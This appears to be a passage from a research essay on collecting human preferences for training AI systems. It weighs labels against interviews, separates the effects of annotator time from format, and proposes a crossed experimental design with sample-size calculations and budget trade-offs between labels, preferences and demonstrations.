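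The Douala study offers some evidence that people were not saying yes to please the interviewer. A third group answered at once but put the answer in a sealed envelope. If people had been trying to please the interviewer, secrecy should have lowered the amounts. It raised them instead, and the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only the yes votes people were definitely sure about.

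However, people who thought for longer did not generally give lower answers. Donfouet and colleagues found no significant relationship between minutes of thought and votes, and most comparisons in the four-country study showed none either. People decided for themselves how long to think, so those who spent an hour may have found the question harder. Still, the results give no reason to expect each extra minute to have a steady effect. Having a chance to think before answering may matter more than how long people think.

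A second visit also costs money, so a researcher with a fixed budget must interview fewer people, which makes the estimate less precise. In their review of the four countries, Cook and colleagues argue that the loss of precision may be worth it, because a larger sample can't correct an average that is 30% to 40% too high. Their argument holds only if the slower answers are closer to the truth.

Tilley, Logar and Günther (2016), in *The effect of giving respondents time to think in a choice experiment*, tested that assumption against what people later did. They asked 803 rural households in South Africa how much they would need to be paid to use a urine-separating toilet and carry the urine to a collection point. They gave 24 hours to think to 177 randomly selected households, whose choices differed significantly from those of the 626 that answered at once. For example, households given time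 to think would have accepted about 1.7 rand in fertiliser per 20-litre container for a weekly five-minute walk, while the others wanted 3.1 rand.

When the researchers then ran a real programme with the same households, people needed far more than either group had said. Taking a day to think had changed households' choices and made those choices a worse guide to their behaviour.

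## What the cases share, and how to separate effort from format

People's choices changed when they had a night to think, even though the format stayed the same, so a comparison of two formats also has to account for time. The table shows the extent to which the seven main comparisons accounted for time, and what else differed between their methods. The comment-filter row refers to the 15-minute experiment in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024).

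| Comparison | What the researchers equalised | What still differed | Which method led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value interviews (Klingefjord and colleagues) | Nothing, since nobody gave preference labels | – | No comparison with labels |
| Reflective dialogue (Blair and colleagues) | Participants and test cases | Minutes, learner, number and choice of examples, suggestions from a model | Dialogue for respectful behaviour, labels for self-driving cars |
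| Questions from a language model (Li and colleagues) | Minutes (5) and learner | Source of the examples, amount of text, a model that adapts its questions | Open questions, for articles |
| Comment filters (Wang and colleagues) | Minutes (15) and participants | Learner, choice of examples, help with wording | Prompts on F1, neither on accuracy |
| Marked passages (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Original model and, to within 9%, minutes per pair of answers | Rewrites by a model, an extra training step, number of training pairs | Marked passages |
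| Legal documents (Yang and colleagues) | Pool of lawyers, tasks and number of judgments | Minutes (4.73 against 1.92), criteria from other experts | Choices |
| Conversation before labelling (Munir and colleagues) | Posts, label scale and number of labels | Minutes, amount of text, a chatbot's questions and summary | No correct answers to compare with |

Extra annotation time could plausibly explain only one of the gains in the last column, the dialogue's lead on respectful behaviour. Two studies equalised annotation time, and marking passages took hardly longer than choosing. In the legal trial and the self-driving car dilemmas, the quicker method performed better.

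Differences in the learner are a more common problem. Wang and colleagues paired each format with the software they thought suited it. They gave prompts to GPT-4 and labels to naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that worked from numerical summaries of the comments. They chose this combination because it had done best on an existing collection of toxic comments. Pairing each format with different software is a sensible way to compare three finished tools, but it can't show how useful the labels themselves were. The label system had to store people's labels to train the classifier, so the researchers could probably give the same labels to GPT-4 without recruiting anyone.

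Language models helped in every case where articulated answers beat labels. They suggested criteria to people judging respect, wrote the questions about articles, reworded prompts for comment filters and rewrote the passages that annotators disliked. The lawyers had no such help when they scored documents, and their rubrics did worse than labels. This help doesn't guarantee better results, since the dialogue about self-driving cars also had it and didn't beat labels. But a developer who copies only the human part of one of these methods may not get the published result.

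None of the seven studies gave people equal time for an interview and for choices between two outputs, then passed each set of answers to the same learner. The two studies that gave equal time used labels on single items instead of choices between two outputs. CH-Wang and colleagues used choices between two outputs, but compared them with marked passages instead of an interview.

### The objection that effort is part of the method

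Psychologists have long doubted that people already have preferences waiting to be recorded. If they did, and extra minutes only helped to record them, giving two methods equal time would seem fair. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people don't carry a complete ranking of options, but construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. One sign of this is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein described in 1971. People may choose option A over option B, yet give B the higher number when they rate both on a scale.

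Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found similar instability in ratings of AI prompts and replies. In one dataset, they picked out 44 cases in which a person had given clearly different scores to the same reply. They judged that in 57% of these cases the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, as when someone rated a simple greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 32%, the person seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. For example, one annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on which occurs to the reader first.

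Wording also affected ratings in a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points on a 0-to-100 scale. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

If preferences form only when people think about them, an interview may work because it takes time. Blair and colleagues give this reason for their dialogue, citing Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article *Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?* for the idea that reflection turns latent values into concrete preferences. Cutting the dialogue to the length of a short labelling session could end it before the person has formed a view. Giving the labelling group more time might not help either, because a person who answers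 at once could spend it giving 100 more labels. The learner would then get a more precise estimate of reactions that the person might reject after a few minutes' thought.

An interview can also uncover misunderstandings that repeated labelling can't. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each applies their own meaning consistently, asking for the same labels again wouldn't reveal the difference, but an interviewer can ask what they mean.

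These are good reasons to pay for people's time, but they don't show that an interview uses that time better than collecting more labels or spending longer on each one. Reflection and articulated answers often come together, but a researcher can provide one without the other. The participants in the vaccine study thought overnight and still answered by choosing between options. Munir and colleagues added a conversation but still collected labels, and the labels people gave changed.

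Labelling can also make people reflect. In the farm study, Blair and colleagues name seven participants who broadened their idea of respect after seeing examples that challenged it. They credit the model's suggestions with a similar effect on five of the seven, so examples alone may have been enough for some. In the study of self-driving cars, one participant noticed the need for new criteria when the usual ones came out equal. People see many more such cases in a long labelling session than in a dialogue about six examples.

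The literature on constructed preferences raises a problem for interviews too, since an interviewer's questions can shape the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether inconsistent answers just come from low effort, and reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. But attention checks only detect people who don't read the question, so more deliberation could still help those who read it and answer immediately.

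The objection leads to a testable prediction. If interviews work by giving people time to form their views, extra minutes should improve interviews more than they improve labelling.

### Better in use, better for the budget, or better because of the format

Whether annotator effort should be equal depends on the question being asked. A company choosing between two finished methods wants to know which works better in normal use, so each should run for its usual length with its usual software, and the researchers should report the time each took alongside the result. Supporters of interviews are right that shortening an interview would spoil this comparison.

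A research team with 100 hours of participants' time wants the best result for that budget. Each method must get the same total time, though the time per person can differ. The team could hold 400 interviews of 15 minutes or 1,200 labelling sessions of five minutes. It should also give each method the best learner available, since it would have no reason to use a worse one.

Finding out why one method did better requires changing one thing at a time. That means using the same learner for both formats, even if it isn't the best one for either, and testing both at the same session lengths.

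The same data can give a different answer to each of these questions. In the hypothetical study from the first section, the interview leads by 8 points in normal use, if people typically label for 5 minutes and talk for 15. When both methods get the same amount of time, labels lead by 5 points at 5 minutes and the interview leads by 2 points at 15. A report that says only that interviews "outperform" labels could mean the 8-point lead in normal use or the 2-point lead at equal time.

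### Crossing the format with the length of the session

To separate the effects of effort and format, a study could randomly assign people to short labelling, long labelling, a short interview or a long interview. Munir and colleagues used a similar design, but they crossed the conversation with whether people had direct experience of the topic, instead of with session length.

The effect of time is the average accuracy of the two long groups minus that of the two short groups. The effect of format is the average of the two interview groups minus that of the two labelling groups. The interaction is the interview's gain from extra time minus the gain for labels:

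interaction = (interview at 15 min − interview at 5 min) − (labels at 15 min − labels at 5 min)

The table gives four hypothetical outcomes. The first four columns of numbers show percentage accuracy, and the last three show percentage points.

| Outcome | Labels, 5 min | Labels, 15 min | Interview, 5 min | Interview, 15 min | Time | Format | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only time matters | 60 | 66 | 60 | 66 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
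| Only format matters | 60 | 60 | 66 | 66 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| Mainly the interview benefits from time | 60 | 61 | 60 | 69 | +5 | +4 | +8 |
| Example from the first section | 60 | 66 | 55 | 68 | +9.5 | −1.5 | +7 |

A study that compared only short labelling with a long interview would report a gain of 6 to 9 points in every row. The other two groups are needed to distinguish the explanations. In the first row, extra time helps however people use it. In the third row, the objection is correct, because labels hardly improve with more time and the interview gains 9 points.

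In the last row, the average effect of format is slightly negative, although the interview does better at 15 minutes. When format and session length interact strongly, the average is misleading on its own, and the useful figures are the differences at each session length, here −5 and +2.

A fifth group could help separate the effect of slower labels from the effect of more labels. At 57 seconds per choice, a person gives about 5 labels in 5 minutes and 16 in 15. The fifth group would give 5 labels in 15 minutes, with about three minutes to think before each choice and nothing to write. If its labels predicted later judgments much better than the 5 quick labels did, thinking time would be helping even when people don't put an answer into words.

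### Keeping everything else the same

People in the short groups need something to do for the other ten minutes, or they will be less tired and perhaps less committed than everyone else. They could do a neutral task, such as talking with the same chatbot about planning a meal. This task should come first, because people may keep thinking about an interview they have just finished.

The same language model should predict everyone's judgments, whether it receives a transcript or labels. The researchers can then train a specialised learner on the labels, such as the small networks that did well on kidney allocation and the self-driving car dilemmas. This analysis takes none of the participants' time and helps answer the budget question.

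The two formats should also cover the same topics and get similar help. Wang and colleagues tried to give each of their systems comparable features. In this study, the model that writes the interview questions could also choose the pairs for the labelling groups. It should not suggest values to anyone, or the study would test its suggestions along with the format.

Comparing two session lengths can show whether the ranking changes, but not the length at which it changes. To find that length, the researchers could score the learner after every minute, as Li and colleagues did. They would still need the short groups, because an interviewer with only five minutes should skip the general opening questions, so the first third of a long interview probably underestimates what a short one can do.

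### Test judgments on another day

All the groups should judge the same test cases in the same way, on another day and without access to their earlier answers. Blair and colleagues collected their test labels right after the dialogue, when people still had its criteria in mind. Wang and colleagues collected theirs before people used any system. That keeps the systems from influencing the test, but it also misses any considered view that people form while using them. A test a week later would capture such a view if it lasts.

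Participants could compare the methods by choosing between two outputs, but this resembles the preference-labelling task and may favour preference data. Preference reversals, in which people favour one option when choosing and the other when rating each separately, suggest that the test format could affect the result. Participants could also rate single replies that neither format had asked about. If one method won on both tests, the evidence that it is better would be stronger.

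Repeating some test cases on a second day would show how consistent people are, which limits how well any learner can do. Suppose each answer to a two-way choice matches a person's settled view with probability q, and mistakes on the two days are independent. The two answers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If people repeat their answers 82% of the time, the probability q that an answer matches their settled view is 0.9. A learner that predicted every settled view correctly would score only 90%. Inconsistency also makes the methods look more alike. If a learner predicts settled views with accuracy a, its measured accuracy is aq + (1 − a)(1 − q), so the measured gap between two methods is 2q − 1 times the real one. With q at 0.9, a measured gap of 5 points means a real gap of 6.25.

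Comparing consistency between groups would also test the theory behind the objection. If an interview helps people form settled preferences, those who had a long one should give the same answers when asked again more often than those who spent the same time labelling. The researchers should also check how well the learner predicts each group's answers with no information about the individuals. An interview that pushed everyone towards similar answers would make people easier to predict without revealing anything about them.

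Consistent ratings are not necessarily good ones, though. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the less consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Some of them may have thought harder, but a person who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will also look consistent. The paper does not establish whether removing the less consistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

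### How many people this would take

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups, and individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² / 5² ≈ 90 people

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Four groups therefore need about 360 people, and adding the group with slow labels brings the total to 450.

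With four groups, the study can detect the average effects of time and format more easily than their interaction. Each average effect compares 180 people with 180, so the study could detect a difference of about 3.5 points. The interaction combines the uncertainty of all four groups, so it would have to be about 7 points to be detected. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would take about 180 people per group, or 720 in total. Detecting the interview's 2-point lead at 15 minutes in the earlier example would take about 565 people in each of the two groups compared, so a study of ordinary size could easily miss a format effect that small.

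A standard deviation of 12 points is plausible if each person judges 20 test cases. At 65% accuracy, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 10.7 points, and real differences between people of 5.5 points bring it to 12. With 60 test cases per person, the standard deviation falls to about 8.3, and 43 people per group would be enough. Adding test cases hardly changes the total time if each judgment takes 57 seconds. With a 15-minute session before the test, about 360 people judging 20 cases each would take 204 hours, while 172 people judging 60 each would take 206. The researchers would recruit fewer people but test each for an hour, and fatigue could become a problem.

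The study would need far fewer people if everyone used both formats. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, about 45 people could replace the 180 in a two-group comparison. Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed only 28 participants to detect a medium-sized effect on precision, partly because each person tried all three systems. But someone who has just explained their values may label differently afterwards. That influence is part of what the study is meant to measure, so separate groups are worth the extra participants here.

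### Dividing a budget between two kinds of data

Developers don't have to choose a single format. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out how to divide a budget between true labels and cheaper preferences. Two AI models each predict an outcome, such as how polite a message is. A person can then supply the true score or only say which prediction is closer to it. Let a preference cost 1 and a true label cost ρ. Preferences belong in the best mix when

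ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

Here e₁ − e₃ is the information that a true label adds to the free predictions, and e₂ − e₃ is the information that a preference adds. If a true label adds 10 units and a preference adds 4, preferences are worth buying once a true label costs more than 2.5 times as much as a preference. Dong and colleagues also prove that if a true label contains information that a preference doesn't, some true labels are necessary, because the uncertainty of the estimate grows without limit as their share approaches zero.

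The useful idea for value elicitation is to compare the ratio of costs with the ratio of information. An interview that takes as long as 16 labels should give the learner at least as much information as those labels would. The formula itself doesn't carry over, because it assumes that a true answer exists and that anyone who knows it also knows which prediction is closer. An interview doesn't settle all of a person's choices in this way, and successive labels from one person overlap, so the information ratio would change during a session. In the test on 5,512 online requests, the researchers computed the preferences from human politeness scores, so nobody spent time giving them, and set the relative costs themselves, at 20 to 200.

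Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, divided a budget of training examples between preference pairs and demonstrations, which are sample answers for a model to imitate. They did more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew beyond that, a larger share of preference pairs usually worked better. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations matched 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

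Training on preferences alone worked poorly, especially in mathematics, where the original model often answered without showing its steps. Training it on demonstrations first, using less than 10% of the budget, taught it the expected style and improved results on analytical tests by 15% to 20%. This small amount of more explicit data made the preferences much more useful.

Most of these results measure the budget in number of examples, which assumes that a demonstration and a preference cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the price of a demonstration from a fifth of the price of a preference to ten times it. They still generally favoured spending more on preferences after some initial demonstrations. For human work, they cite $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference, so a demonstration costs 0.75 to 1.5 times as much. But workers in Wu and colleagues' study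 needed about 15 minutes to write an answer and one minute to compare two. If price followed time, a demonstration would cost about 15 times as much as a preference, which is above the range Raghavendra and colleagues tested.

We can't infer much about interviews from the threshold of 1,000 examples. A demonstration shows what a good answer looks like without stating what anyone values, and no single person could supply 1,000 examples in 15 minutes. The models were also small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The general pattern, that a small amount of explicit information makes later preferences easier to learn from, seems more likely to carry over.

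The crossed design could test this with one more group of about 90 people, who would talk for 5 minutes and label for 10. If the learner predicted their judgments better than those of either 15-minute group, combining the formats would be a better use of the time than either format alone. The order might also matter. An interview at the start could help people decide what they care about before they choose, while one at the end could cover choices that seemed to conflict.
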